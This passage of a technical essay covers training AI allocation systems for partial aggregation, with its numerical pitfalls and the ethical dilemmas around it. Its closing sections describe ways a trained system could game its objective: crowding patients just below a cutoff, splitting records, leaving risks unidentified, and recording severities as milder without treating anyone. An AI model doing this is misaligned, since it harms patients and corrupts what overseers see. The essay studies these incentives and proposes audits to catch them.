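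Gradients are slightly less vulnerable to rounding, because the software calculates each headache's marginal weight of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ separately before adding the contributions to each shared parameter. If more serious claims have already brought that total to 4, adding another headache's contribution doesn't change it. Many large models train partly in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. In that format, adding even a broken finger's 0.0028 to a total of 1 leaves the total unchanged.

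Rounding here makes the result depend on the order in which the program adds the claims. It happens to enforce the verdict that no number of headaches outweighs a death, but it also removes broken fingers, whose weight the designer may have chosen deliberately. The simplest remedy is to count identical claims and multiply the weight of one by the count. Where claims differ, the program can keep its totals in 64-bit arithmetic, which has about 16 significant digits. When comparing two options, it can leave out everyone who fares the same under both.

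### Batches that leave out the strongest claim

Training software usually estimates the gradient from a batch, a small random sample of the data. This works for a separable objective, because the average over many batches equals the full gradient. It fails for a cutoff that depends on the strongest competing claim, because that claim may be missing from the batch.

Suppose a decision affects 10,000 people, one of whom is dying while the rest have broken fingers. When the objective is calculated over everyone, each finger has a marginal weight of 0.0028. A batch of 100 leaves out the dying person 99% of the time. The strongest claim in the batch is then another broken finger, so every finger counts in full. Averaged over all batches, a finger's marginal weight is 0.99, about 350 times too high. Running more batches does not help, because each repeats the same error.

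A smooth maximum adds its own error, because it exceeds the true maximum by an amount that depends on the number of claims and so changes with the batch size. The designer can fix both problems by finding the strongest competing claim in the whole decision before dividing it into batches, and storing that value with each claim. If decisions are small, the designer can instead keep all the claims from one decision in the same batch.

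A cap on the total fails in a similar way. With a cap of B = 0.5 and 10,000 headaches, the true marginal weight of a headache is 2 × 10⁻⁹, but a batch of 100 gives 0.82. Multiplying the batch total by 100 corrects this case but can make the weight far too small when harms are rare. If only 20 of the 10,000 people have broken fingers, the true total is 1 and each finger's marginal weight is 0.14. A batch with one broken finger gives an estimated total of 5 and a marginal weight of 0.00005.

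The cap affects the gradient only through the factor exp(−S/B), where S is the total of the small harms. The software can therefore calculate S over all the data without computing gradients, then use the factor as a fixed weight for every batch. It has to recalculate S regularly because S changes as the system learns.

Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, can also distort priorities. Paulus and colleagues recommend it for numerical stability when τ is small. But a batch with ten deaths may produce a gradient ten times as long as a batch with one, and clipping can make the two count equally. Setting the limit high enough that clipping is rare avoids most of this distortion.

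### Scoring held-out decisions with the hard rule

Since the smooth loss changes with τ and the trained system only approximates its optimum, the designer needs a separate test on decisions that weren't used in training. Lanctot and colleagues ran such a test. They ranked 52,958 players of the board game Diplomacy by training on the smooth loss, then counted the pairs of players that the ranking misordered in 3,000 held-out games. On average, it got 8.10 of the 21 pairs in each game wrong, compared with 8.34 for Elo ratings. The error later rose as training continued, probably because the ranking had begun to overfit the training games. A designer who uses hard scores to decide when to stop training should keep a further set of decisions for the final test.

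An allocation system's hard score is the total severity of the relevant claims it leaves unmet, or of all unmet claims when none is relevant. Comparing this score with the best possible one separates the error due to smoothing from the error due to poor training. In Ana and Ben's case, the hard rule's best allocation gives Ben just over five hours, which takes him barely below 0.1 and leaves a score of 0.240. The best allocation under the smooth objective scores 0.257, and the one that training reached without the intermediate stages scores 0.330. Of the 0.090 gap, 0.017 comes from smoothing and 0.073 from poor training, and a better training schedule can remove only the latter.

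The designer should also repeat the test with slightly different cutoffs, because a tiny change in one person's severity can make the hard score jump. If the cutoff is 0.09 instead of 0.1, Ben's claim counts again under the allocation that scored 0.240, and that allocation's score rises to 0.340. Under the allocation from the smooth objective, Ben received more than an hour of extra care, which lowered his severity to 0.086, so that allocation's score stays at 0.257.

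## Which anti-aggregative verdicts survive

The verdict most at risk is that no number of headaches outweighs a death. Suppose an objective scores each person separately and adds the scores, with a penalty c above zero for a headache and a finite penalty C for a death. Then more than C/c headaches outweigh the death. Better training cannot restore the verdict, because it brings the system closer to an objective that lacks it.

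This proof doesn't depend on smoothness, so an objective with jumps also fails if it meets the same three conditions. A designer who wants the verdict to hold for any number of headaches has to drop one of them. The cubic step violates the positive-loss condition because its weight is exactly zero below the band. A barrier violates the finite-loss condition. Caps on total small harm and cutoffs that depend on the strongest competing claim violate separate scoring. Logistic weights, power functions, concave transforms and fixed penalties meet all three conditions, so at best they prioritize a dying person over headaches up to a stated number.

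A designer might settle for a weaker verdict, that ten deaths outweigh any number of headaches even though one death does not. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, gives a proof about tortured lives that rules this out for any separable ranking. Applied to the running example, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose that some number of headaches, k, is at least as bad as one death.
2. Add a death to both sides. Then k headaches and a death are at least as bad as two deaths.
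3. Go back to the original comparison and add k headaches to both sides. Then 2k headaches are at least as bad as k headaches and a death.
4. By transitivity, 2k headaches are at least as bad as two deaths. Repeating the argument shows that 10k headaches are at least as bad as ten.

Ten deaths can therefore outweigh any number of headaches only if one death does. A cap avoids this restriction because it is not separable. With B = 10, about 1,054 headaches outweigh one death, but no number of headaches outweighs ten deaths. Mogensen finds separability extremely compelling, though less so than transitivity, and cites Derek Parfit's remark that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children. Under a cap, however, headaches that nobody can treat are relevant to whether a system should save someone's limb.

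### The running verdicts under each objective

The table tests each objective against the verdicts from the specification, using the earlier settings. It assumes exact severities, perfect training and a single decision.

| Objective | Enough lost limbs outweigh a death | No number of headaches outweighs a death | Broken fingers equal to one death | Headaches count in full when nothing else is at stake |
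|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Kept, from 4 limbs | Lost above 1,000 | 20 | Kept |
| Logistic weight, τ = 0.0062 | Kept, from 4 | Kept up to 8.6 billion | 64,000 | Slightly distorted |
| Logistic weight in log severity | Kept, from 4 | Kept up to 100 billion | 340 | Lost if headaches differ in severity |
| Power function, s³ | Kept, from 38 | Kept up to 1 billion | 8,000 | Lost if headaches differ in severity |
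| Cubic step | Kept, from 4 | Kept for any number | No number | Lost |
| Cubic step with a floor | Kept, from 4 | Kept up to 8.6 billion | 172 million | Kept |
| Relative cutoff, scored in pairs, logistic weight | Kept, from 4 | Kept up to 8.6 billion | 64,000 | Kept |
| Relative cutoff, scored in pairs, cubic step | Kept, from 4 | Kept for any number | No number | Kept |
| Atkinson transform, γ = 4.755 | Only from 12 million | Kept up to 8.6 billion | 154 million | Kept for people in good health |
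| Cap on headaches only, B = 0.5 | Kept, from 4 | Kept for any number | 20 | Kept |
| Fixed penalty on the death, λ = 8.6 million | Only from 29 million | Kept up to 8.6 billion | 172 million | Kept |
| Barrier s/(1 − s), or lexicographic training | Lost | Kept for any number | No number | Kept |

Two objectives keep the verdicts on limbs and headaches however many people are involved, but neither is separable. The pairwise score with a cubic step produces cycles, and the cap makes each choice depend on people whom the choice doesn't affect. If the designer can state a maximum population, the cubic step with a floor comes closest to the specification while scoring each person separately.

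### Fleurbaey and Tungodden's dilemma

The table covers only the objectives discussed so far, but economists have asked whether any ranking could do better. In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) consider a ranking on which tiny gains to well-off people never justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off person, however many people gain. They also assume replication invariance, meaning that copying every person in two outcomes the same number of times doesn't change how the outcomes rank. They prove that a ranking that meets both conditions must give the worst-off person full priority, even when a tiny gain to that person requires a substantial sacrifice from any number of others.

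Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, illustrate the conflict using an example of 500 people, of whom 100 have a well-being of 0 and 400 have a well-being of 200.

1. Each step raises one badly off person from 0 to 3 and costs each of the 400 well-off people 1. Suppose every such step is an improvement. After 100 steps, the badly off are at 3 and the well-off have fallen to 100.
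2. Now take a group of five, with one person at 3 and four at 100. Suppose it would be better for the one to fall to 0 if the other four rose to 200.
3. Copying this group 100 times gives the 500 people after the last step. By replication invariance, it would be better to return them all to where they started, which contradicts the first point.

An allocator cannot avoid this problem by picking an option without ranking them all. If all 101 stages are options, choosing any of the first 100 is wrong because the next stage is available, and choosing the last is wrong because the first is available. Fleurbaey and colleagues note that a model of pairwise complaints, which they trace to Thomas Nagel and Scanlon, satisfies all their other conditions but produces cycles, as relative cutoffs also do.

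The example gives priority only to people who are far worse off than those who bear the losses. Sakamoto considers a condition without that restriction, under which for any gain to a worse-off person, at any level of well-being, there is some smaller loss that any number of better-off people should bear to provide it. Sakamoto shows that only leximin satisfies this condition together with replication invariance and two standard conditions. Leximin compares the worst-off people in two outcomes, then the second worst-off if those tie, and so on.

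### Where each objective leaves Sakamoto's sequence

Sakamoto also proves that the conflict does not depend on replication invariance. In the proof's earlier example, each of the first 201 steps gives a different badly off person 0.3 and takes 0.001 from each of 8,040 well-off people. Later steps help ten well-off people at a time and harm the badly off, until everyone is worse off than at the start.

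The proof needs a slightly stronger assumption than the one Sakamoto states. The stated assumption covers only a person who is still the worst off after being helped, but the proof also uses cases where the person helped overtakes others.

An objective that gives each outcome a single score, and never improves when everyone becomes worse off, must count at least one step in this sequence as a worsening. Suppose the badly off start with a severity of 0.5 and the well-off with 0. A plain sum counts the first step as a worsening. The cubic step function accepts 51 steps and rejects the 52nd, which would bring each well-off person's severity to 0.052. The logistic weight at τ = 0.0062 rejects the 66th. A cap of B = 0.25 on the losses of the well-off accepts all 201 steps, then rejects the first attempt to relieve ten well-off people, because reducing their losses barely changes the score once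 the cap is full.

The proof applies only on scales where a person can lose more in total, while still counting as well off, than the gain named in the demand for aggregation. In the running example, that gain is 0.3, a limb saved, but a person can lose only 0.05 before the cubic weight rises above zero. The cubic step, with a plain sum to break ties, can then meet both demands and still prefer any outcome that is better for everyone. Sakamoto's claim that limiting the range of well-being doesn't significantly change the results is true only if the range leaves enough room above the threshold.

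The drawback of consistency on the shorter scale is that a dying person is guaranteed protection only from people who each lose a total of no more than 0.05.

### Letting the weights depend on population size

Another way to resolve the dilemma is to give up replication invariance. In *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, Asheim and Zuber describe the original dilemma as a choice between dictatorship by a single worst-off person and dictatorship by unboundedly many better-off people. They resolve it by giving people less weight the higher they rank in well-being.

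A simple rule of this type is the geometric Gini, which gives the best-off person a weight of 1, the next 2, the next 4, and so on. The worst-off person has more weight than everyone else combined. Fleurbaey and colleagues show how this makes the ranking depend on population size. Two people at 3 and 10 score 16, while two people at 5 score 15, so the unequal group ranks higher. With two copies of each person, the unequal group scores 66 and the equal group 75, so the order reverses.

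Sakamoto objects that rank-discounting neglects most of a large population. In one example, the rule adds up the square roots of people's well-being, giving each person about 1% less weight than the person ranked just below. In a population of a million where everyone starts at 100, a loss of 10 to the worst-off person outweighs a gain of 200 to each of the 999,000 best-off people. Sakamoto proves that under every rule of this type, once the population is large enough, large gains to a fixed share of people cannot outweigh one person's small loss.

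Sakamoto's own threshold rule instead increases the extra weight on losses below the threshold as the population grows. Suppose that death takes someone from the threshold to 1 unit below it, and that preventing it must outweigh preventing a headache for each of n people above it. A loss below the threshold must then have about n/1,000 times the weight of a loss above it, or 1,000 times in a city of a million and a million times in a population of a billion. In each case, one death equals the loss of a limb by about 0.33% of the population, so the verdict on limbs survives as a verdict about the share of the population that loses a limb.

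Headaches gain weight in the same way when they affect people already below the threshold. With a billion people, one such headache counts as much as 3,300 limbs lost by people who remain above the threshold. Sakamoto also concedes that the rule can impose a great sacrifice on one person for large gains to everyone else, and suggests limiting this with a bounded transform.

In training, the designer has to set n to the size of the whole population. Software that took n from a batch of 1,000 people would give the badly off almost no extra protection.

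### Many decisions about the same people

The same accumulation can happen in practice when a system makes many decisions about the same people. Suppose that each decision can save one life by giving a headache to each of the same million people. If the system scores 300 such decisions one at a time, it saves the life every time. Each of the million people has then lost 0.3 in total, as much as from losing a limb. Since 1,000 lost limbs are enough to equal 300 deaths, the series as a whole is wrong by the verdict on limbs, even though each decision was right by the verdict on headaches and the system had to make it.

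Applying the weight to each person's running total prevents this, but the protection ends suddenly. With the cubic step, the system saves the first 50 patients and lets the 51st die. With the logistic weight at τ = 0.0062, it saves 44. The patient it lets die has the same claim as the first one it saved. A lottery can decide who gets help if the designer knows all the cases in advance, but when patients arrive one at a time, those who fall ill later have worse protection.

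Starting a new tally each year would restore the protection, but would also let the system impose 50 headaches a year on each person without counting them. Over 60 years, their severities would add up to three times that of a death. Few people would accept that a lifetime of occasional headaches is worse than dying young, so the designer may doubt that severities add up within a life. Gradually discounting old losses is a possible compromise, but the discount rate then determines how many lives the system saves.

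### What estimation error does to a verdict

Severity estimates are never exact. Suppose that an evaluator is right on average but makes normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.02, independently for each person. About one headache in 140 then gets a score above 0.05. Below the cutoff, the logistic weight at τ = 0.0062 grows about fivefold for each 0.01 of severity, so a few overestimated headaches add more to the total than all the others. Averaging the cost over these errors gives the following critical numbers for headaches:

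| Standard error | Logistic weight, τ = 0.0062 | Cubic step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6 billion | No number |
| 0.01 | 140 million | 18 billion |
| 0.02 | 800,000 | 100,000 |

The cubic step gives perfect protection when the estimates are exact, but it gives less protection than the logistic when their standard error is 0.02. Its weight rises faster just above 0.05, where most of the harmful errors fall. Averaging four independent estimates for each person halves the standard error to 0.01, which makes the cubic step the better choice again.

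If the evaluator instead makes the same error about every headache, the error does not average out as the number of people grows. Suppose it scores every headache at 0.041, two standard errors too high. The logistic's critical number falls to about 330,000, but the cubic step still excludes every headache. The cubic step would fail only if the shared estimate exceeded 0.05, which has a probability of about 0.7%. A zero tail is therefore most useful when the evaluator estimates an ailment's severity once, from many cases, and applies the result to everybody.

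A cap has a similar weakness if the designer uses the cubic step to decide how much of each claim goes under it. With a standard error of 0.02 and B = 0.5, overestimated headaches fall partly outside the cap, and about 50,000 of them outweigh a death.

The barrier s/(1 − s) fails at the other end of the scale, near s = 1. If the evaluator scores a dying person at 0.98 instead of 1, the penalty falls from infinity to 49, and about 49,000 headaches outweigh it.

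Critical numbers depend almost entirely on the tail of the error distribution, which is only assumed to be normal here. An auditor should therefore calculate them from the evaluator's measured errors, including how often it badly overestimates minor ailments. If one headache in 10,000 gets a score of 0.3, perhaps because the evaluator misreads a description, about 33,000 headaches are enough to outweigh a death under either weight.

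### Spectrum arguments

Strict verdicts about headaches also face an objection from philosophers who join a grave harm to a trivial one through many small steps. Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, sets out a version about pain, based on the work of Larry Temkin:

1. A finite sequence of pains leads from torture to the discomfort of a hangnail, with only a slight difference in intensity at each step.
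2. For any period at one intensity, some much longer period at the next lower intensity is worse.
3. "Worse than" is transitive. Whenever one outcome is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, the first is also worse than the third.

It follows that some number of years with a hangnail is worse than two years of torture. Temkin finds this conclusion implausible and thinks that, together with the first two premises, this gives strong reason to doubt the third. The argument works equally well for the severity of an illness and the number of people who have it.

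Smoothing does not refute this argument. Under the logistic weight at τ = 0.0062, one claim of 0.15 equals 1.07 claims of 0.14, one of 0.10 equals 3.3 of 0.09, and one of 0.06 equals 6 of 0.05. Each exchange rate is finite, and none looks outrageous. Multiplying the rates for each step from death to a headache gives 8.6 billion. The smoothed objective therefore satisfies every premise and implies the conclusion that enough headaches outweigh one death, though the number required is larger than any population the system will face.

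The designer can make the steepest step gentler, but only up to a point. If 3.3 lost limbs equal one death and 8.6 billion headaches do too, the exchange rates for the steps between a lost limb and a headache must multiply to about 2.6 billion. With about 30 steps of 0.01 between the two, at least one step must have a rate of 2.06 or more. Spreading the protection evenly from death to a headache would reduce the rate to about 1.26 per step, but it would then take about 9 million lost limbs to equal one death. If the verdict on headaches has to hold for any number of headaches and the objective is separable, at least one rate must be infinite.

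#### The charge of hypersensitivity

Pummer identifies two ways to reject the second premise, each matching one of the designer's options. The first lets a slight difference in intensity outweigh any difference in duration, which Pummer calls fanaticism about slight differences. The cubic step does the same at the lower edge of its band, where a slight difference in intensity outweighs any difference in the number of people. The second lets extra duration count for less and less, up to a limit, as a cap does with additional headaches.

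Pummer argues against such a limit with a case from Caspar Hare. You will toss a coin. On heads you die at once, and on tails you suffer pain for many years and then die. You can accept a candy bar to eat before you die if the coin lands heads, but accepting it would make the pain last far longer if the coin lands tails. You should surely refuse if the extra pain would last long enough. But if the pain is already so long that further years hardly count, the limit implies that you should accept.

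In Pummer's view, both options make the overall judgment hypersensitive to differences in intensity. The same objection applies to views that give up transitivity. A relative cutoff moves the hypersensitivity from comparisons between neighbouring harms to comparisons with a third harm. Neighbouring harms are always relevant to each other, so enough claims of 0.05 outweigh one of 0.06, and so on down the sequence. But under the cubic step, enough claims of 0.06 outweigh a death, while no number of claims of 0.05 does.

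Pummer argues that anyone who rejects hypersensitivity in the first kind of comparison should also reject it in the second. The conclusion about hangnails follows from this stronger premise without transitivity. A designer who adopts a relative cutoff only to escape spectrum arguments therefore accepts cycles for little benefit.

#### Whether vagueness removes the problem

A spectrum argument resembles the sorites paradox, in which a difference of one millimetre never seems to separate tall people from the rest, yet not everyone is tall. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, argues that at least some spectrum arguments have the same solution as the sorites paradox. On one prominent theory of vagueness, a statement containing a vague word is true only if it is true under every acceptable way of making that word precise. It can then be true that a cutoff exists,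 even though there is no particular point where it is true that the cutoff lies. "Better than" may be vague in this way, because it may be vague how much weight different considerations have.

Pummer (2020), in *Sorites On What Matters*, rejects the analogy between spectrum arguments and sorites arguments. Even if they have the same structure, their content differs, and one difference is hypersensitivity. An unnoticed cutoff for the word "tall" matters little, but a cutoff for which harms can add up to outweigh a death would make a slight difference in severity more important than any number of people.

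If Thomas is right, the designer still has no reason to choose a sigmoid. Suppose every cutoff from 0.06 to 0.15 is an acceptable way to make relevance precise. Headaches and broken fingers are then irrelevant to a death under all of them, lost limbs are relevant under all of them, and the status of a claim of 0.1 is indeterminate. A sigmoid removes that indeterminacy by counting the claim for half. An auditor who accepts that relevance is vague could instead apply the hard rule at several cutoffs and refer a case to a person whenever the results differ.

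#### Gradual lexical views

Some defenders of strict priority deny that they need a sharp line. *Clarifying lexical thresholds* (Vinding, 2020) discusses a sequence that starts with burning at 500°C for a day. Each step lowers the temperature by 10 degrees and multiplies the time by ten, until the sequence ends at 50°C for 10⁴⁵ days. If every step makes things worse, the last stage seems worse than the first, although 50°C is merely uncomfortable.

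Vinding replies that the sequence confuses the stimulus with the experience. Many separate moments of feeling uncomfortably hot differ from a long exposure to 50°C, which would almost certainly become much worse than uncomfortable. A lexical view can therefore refer to the person's state of mind, such as whether the suffering is so bad that they cannot consent to it. This state may come in degrees, but Vinding argues that wholly bearable and wholly unbearable suffering still differ clearly, so one instance of the unbearable kind can be worse than any number of instances of the bearable kind.

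This is a good reason to base severity on what people experience, and to keep a tally of each person's harms in case repeated small ones become unbearable. But a separable objective still has the abrupt break described earlier.

Vinding also points out that rejecting lexical views requires its own assumptions. Anyone who adds up mild discomforts until they outweigh a day of extreme suffering assumes that both can be measured on one numerical scale that is valid across people. Every objective in the table relies on that assumption, including those that prioritize saving the dying person over relieving any number of headaches.

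One of these objectives reproduces the gradual pattern, in which the gravest harm has strict priority over the mildest but no harm has strict priority over the one just below it. With a cap of B = 0.5 on headaches, a death outweighs any number of headaches, but enough headaches outweigh a lost limb and enough lost limbs outweigh a death.

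## Incentives the smoothed objective creates

The verdicts in the last section concern choices between fixed claims, but a trained system can also affect the claims. It decides how far to relieve each one, and it may influence how many people share a harm, how certain the harm is and how the records describe it. Some of these decisions improve the score without helping the people whom partial aggregation puts first. The figures below use the logistic weight with θ = 0.1 and τ = 0.0062 unless the text gives another curve.

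### Crowding just below the cutoff

Because marginal weight peaks near the cutoff, reducing a claim from 0.11 to 0.09 lowers the objective by 0.077, while the same reduction for a dying person lowers it by only 0.020. The first reduction removes 84% of the claim's contribution to the objective, even though the person still has more than four fifths of the original claim.

Suppose a clinic has 50 hours of care, and each hour lowers anyone's severity by 0.02. Spending all 50 hours on one dying patient restores that patient to health and lowers the objective by 1. Spending one hour on each of 50 people with severity 0.11 lowers the objective by 3.8, so the system lets the patient die. Under ARC, each of the 50 has a claim of only 0.02, because that is all they stand to lose in this choice, and claims that small are irrelevant when another person's life is at stake.

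The hard objective L has a larger version of this fault, since it falls by about 0.11 when a claim of 0.11 drops below the cutoff. But its gradient doesn't reflect that gain, so training is less likely to find it. Smoothing makes the gain smaller but adds a slope that training can follow toward it.

If care is equally effective for everyone, the system keeps treating a person near the cutoff until their severity falls to about 0.084, where their marginal weight drops to 1, the same as for graver claims. An auditor can plot everyone's severity after the system has acted and look for a cluster near 0.084, with few people just above it. Running the plain sum on the same cases shows how much clustering to expect without the cutoff.

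The fix is a function whose marginal weight never falls as severity rises. The simplest is max(0, s − 0.05), the kinked function from the first section, which excludes headaches and broken fingers but undercounts moderate claims. Four lost limbs then count for 1.00 and a death for 0.95, so the first verdict holds. Any curve that excludes harms up to 0.05 and counts a lost limb for more relative to a death would need a marginal weight that rises and then falls, which would bring back crowding.

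This curve removes the bonus for crossing the cutoff, but the system still narrowly makes the wrong choice. The 50 hours are now worth 1.00 if the clinic spreads them over the 50 people and 0.95 if it saves the patient. Only a score based on what each person gains from the choice, such as the pairwise score D, treats the 50 people's gains of 0.02 each as irrelevant.

### Splitting and bundling claims

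If n people share a total harm of 1 equally, each has a claim of 1/n, and their weighted claims sum to n × (1/n) × w(1/n) = w(1/n), the weight of one share.

| People sharing the harm | Severity for each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.064 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |

Both the weight and the penalty per unit of harm rise with severity, so spreading the same harm more thinly always lowers the total penalty. The specification requires this when the alternative is a death, but it is a mistake when nothing so grave is at stake. A thousand untreated broken fingers carry a penalty of 0.016, less than a third of that for one claim at the cutoff, so a system that can close a minor injuries clinic will do so for a very small gain elsewhere.

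The small floor from the section on sigmoidal weights does not prevent this. Under the cubic step with that floor, the thousand fingers count for only about six millionths. A relative cutoff works better because it counts the fingers in full, at 50, when nothing graver is at stake. But it also gives the system a reason to group the clinic's closure with a decision about someone's life, because the fingers then count for only 0.016. The system should therefore have no control over how choices are grouped.

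Splitting can also happen in the records alone. If software enters one patient's claim of 0.3 as six separate problems of 0.05, the weighted total falls from 0.3 to about 0.0001. Claimants have the opposite incentive, to combine their claims. Four family members with broken fingers have a weighted total of 0.00006 if they claim separately, but 0.2 if they submit a single household claim of 0.2, which is over 3,000 times as much. Partial aggregation compares the claims of individuals, so the designer should combine all of one person's problems and keep different people's apart before applying any weight.

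An auditor can test for both faults by rewriting cases. Splitting one patient's file into several records or merging a household's files should not change the score. When no more serious claim is at stake, the auditor can also spread a fixed total over 2, 10, 20 and 100 people and check that the score doesn't fall.

### Spreading harm over chances

A system can also spread the risk of a harm across many people. Suppose 1,000 people each face a 1-in-1,000 risk of death. If the designer applies the weight to each person's expected harm of 0.001, the total penalty is about 0.0000001. If the designer applies it to each possible outcome and then averages, the penalty is 1, the same as for one certain death. The first method lets the system replace a known victim with a small risk to each of many people and incur almost no penalty.

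A designer can adopt that method without realising it. An evaluator trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average severity of similar cases. A patient with a 1% chance of death and no other problem then gets a severity of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.000000005. Averaging the penalty over the possible outcomes would give 0.01.

The same objective discourages the system from identifying who is in danger. If a free test could show which of the 1,000 people will die, running it would raise the loss from almost nothing to 1, even if the result changed nobody's outcome. A system that decides which tests to order would learn to leave such people unidentified. Applying the weight to outcomes removes this incentive, because the expected loss is 1 both before and after the test.

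#### The ex ante and ex post views

Philosophers have debated the same choice. On an ex ante view, a person's claim depends on their expected loss before the outcome is known. On an ex post view, it matters that someone will suffer the harm, even if nobody yet knows who. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) lists Johann Frick among the defenders of the ex ante view and Michael Otsuka among the defenders of the ex post view.

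In one of Steuwer's cases, somebody must release a hazard over either Florida or California. In Florida, one known man would lose a leg, while in California, forty million people would face a small risk of death. If the objective applies its weights to expected harm and counts a lost leg as 0.3, it chooses California even if more than 460,000 Californians will die, because each person's risk is little more than 1%. Rüger (2018) argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that contractualists, who ask whether a policy can be justified to each person, would find the implications of the ex ante view very hard to accept. He recommends an ex post approach.

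The ex post view can reject policies that improve everyone's prospects. Suppose a vaccine protects 100 million children from a disease of severity 0.05 but gives each an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. The vaccine spares each child 50,000 times as much expected harm as it imposes. But about 100 children will die from it, and the cubic step gives the disease no weight, so an objective based on outcomes rejects the vaccine. One repair is to consider each person's prospects as a whole and give nobody a claim against an option that improves theirs.

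A further argument against the ex post view concerns separateness, the idea that a claim's relevance should depend on comparing individuals one at a time. With headaches as the minor harm, it goes as follows:

1. A 99% risk of death to one person outweighs any number of headaches.
2. Suppose 99 million people instead each hold one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and whoever holds the winning ticket dies. The chance that someone dies is still 99%, so an ex post view again treats headaches as irrelevant.
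3. If only one person held a ticket, headaches would be relevant. People drive to a pharmacy for aspirin, although every trip puts pedestrians at a tiny risk of death.
4. The last two cases differ only in how many people face the same tiny risk. If relevance depends on comparing individuals, headaches must be relevant in both.

#### Small risks of grave harms

The ex ante view also seems wrong when an allocator must choose between saving one person from certain death and preventing a lottery that will kill 800 of eight million other people. Saving the 800 requires each person's 1-in-10,000 risk to be relevant to a certain death. If relevance doesn't depend on the other people who face the risk, it also shouldn't matter whether the lottery will kill 800 of them or has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing them all. The allocator should then remove that chance instead of saving 100 people from certain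 death, since the expected numbers of deaths are 800 and 100.

This seems inconsistent with treating headaches as relevant to a tiny risk of death. The answer is to separate a claim's power to remain relevant from its power to make other claims irrelevant. The first depends on the worst harm the person could suffer, and the second on their expected harm. In a pairwise score, each claim then contributes

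eᵢ · σ((xᵢ/m − θ)/τ),

where eᵢ is the person's expected loss, xᵢ is the largest loss they might suffer, m is the largest expected loss on the other side, and σ is the logistic function.

The table compares this rule with the two simpler methods, both using an absolute cutoff.

| Choice | Weight on expected harm | Weight on outcomes | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save one person from certain death, or the 800 people a lottery will kill | The one | The 800 | The 800 |
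| Save 100 people from certain death, or remove a 1-in-10,000 chance that eight million die | The 100 | The eight million | The eight million |
| Save one person from a 99% risk of death, or 99 million people from headaches | The one | The one | The one |
| Prevent the lottery among 99 million people, or 99 million headaches | The headaches | The lottery | The headaches |

The most common ex post views in philosophy imply that we should save the 100 people in the second case, because probably none of the eight million will die. Averaging the cost over outcomes doesn't imply this.

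The main dispute is over the last row. Critics think it bizarre to protect a known person from any number of headaches but not someone whose identity is still unknown. Defenders reply that someone certain to die has a powerful complaint, which nobody in the lottery has. They also point out that making in-flight entertainment systems adds to air pollution and so very probably causes at least one death, but it is far from obvious that manufacturers should stop.

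In the United States, there is roughly one fatal injury for every ten million car trips. At that rate, an objective that averages over outcomes has the awkward result of permitting a trip to fetch aspirin only if it cured at least 860 headaches. The combined rule permits the trip, but it lets a system make headaches count by dividing one person's risk among many people. It also needs pairwise comparisons, which can produce cycles. For a system that makes many decisions about large populations, averaging over outcomes is the safer default, with an explicit exception for everyday risks if the designer wants one.

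A relative cutoff needs more care because many training programs simulate possible outcomes and average the results. If the program applies the cutoff separately within each simulation, headaches count in full whenever the endangered person survives. With the 99% risk, the person survives in 1% of simulations, and in those the 99 million headaches count as a harm of 99,000. Averaged over all simulations, the headaches count for about 990 and the death for 0.99, so the system prevents the headaches. To avoid this, the program has to use everyone's prospects to determine which harms are relevant before it simulates anything.

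The results can also depend on how the data identify people. Suppose a laboratory has mixed up two patients' samples, and one sample shows a fatal condition. If the data list the patients by name, each has a 50% risk of death, and a competing claim of 0.09 is relevant because its ratio to that risk is 0.18. If the data list them by sample, one patient is certain to die and the ratio is only 0.09. One proposal is to describe people so that each claim matches the risk they would assign to themselves. This favours listing by name when the patients know no more than the hospital, but it doesn't resolve the general case where patients know more than the system does.

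To test for spreading over chances, an auditor can replace a known victim with an equal lottery among 1,000 people and compare the scores. The auditor can also add information about who is at risk without changing what happens to anyone. If this worsens the score, the objective rewards not knowing who is at risk.

### Pressure on severity estimates

The discussion so far has assumed that severity estimates are accurate, but people who make claims, and systems that process them, may also gain by changing those estimates. Reporting a severity of 0.08 as 0.12 raises the claim's penalty from 0.003 to 0.115, a factor of about 38, so the system gives much more priority to reducing it. In a plain sum, the same exaggeration raises the penalty by only half.

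Exaggerating a claim and easing one both change the penalty along the same curve, so a curve that reduces crowding also reduces the reward for exaggeration.

| Cost of a claim | Gain from easing 0.11 to 0.09 | Largest effect of overstating a claim by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, s | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Hard objective L | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Logistic weight, τ = 0.0062 | 0.077 | 0.044 |
| Cubic step, 0 up to 0.05 and 1 from 0.15 | 0.040 | 0.023 |
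| Logistic weight in log severity | 0.030 | 0.016 |
| max(0, s − 0.05) | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Every smooth curve in the table does better than the hard objective. But with a hard cutoff, only people close to it gain more from a small exaggeration than they would under a plain sum. With a wide transition, more people gain extra from exaggerating, though by a smaller amount.

A relative cutoff also gives people an incentive to overstate their own claims, because doing so can make other people's claims irrelevant. Suppose one person may lose a limb and 30 others have broken fingers. The fingers are relevant and outweigh the limb by 1.5 to 0.3. If the first person's reported severity rises to 0.53, each finger keeps only 29% of its weight and the fingers' total falls to 0.43, so the limb now outweighs them. In a plain sum, the person would have to report a severity above 1.5, which is beyond the top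 of the scale.

The system itself has an incentive to make claims look smaller. It could assess patients just after they take painkillers, or summarise their notes in milder language. Moving a recorded severity across the cutoff without treatment lowers the objective as much as real relief would. Language-model evaluators may be easy to influence this way, since Zheng and colleagues found that merely reordering a text could change a score.

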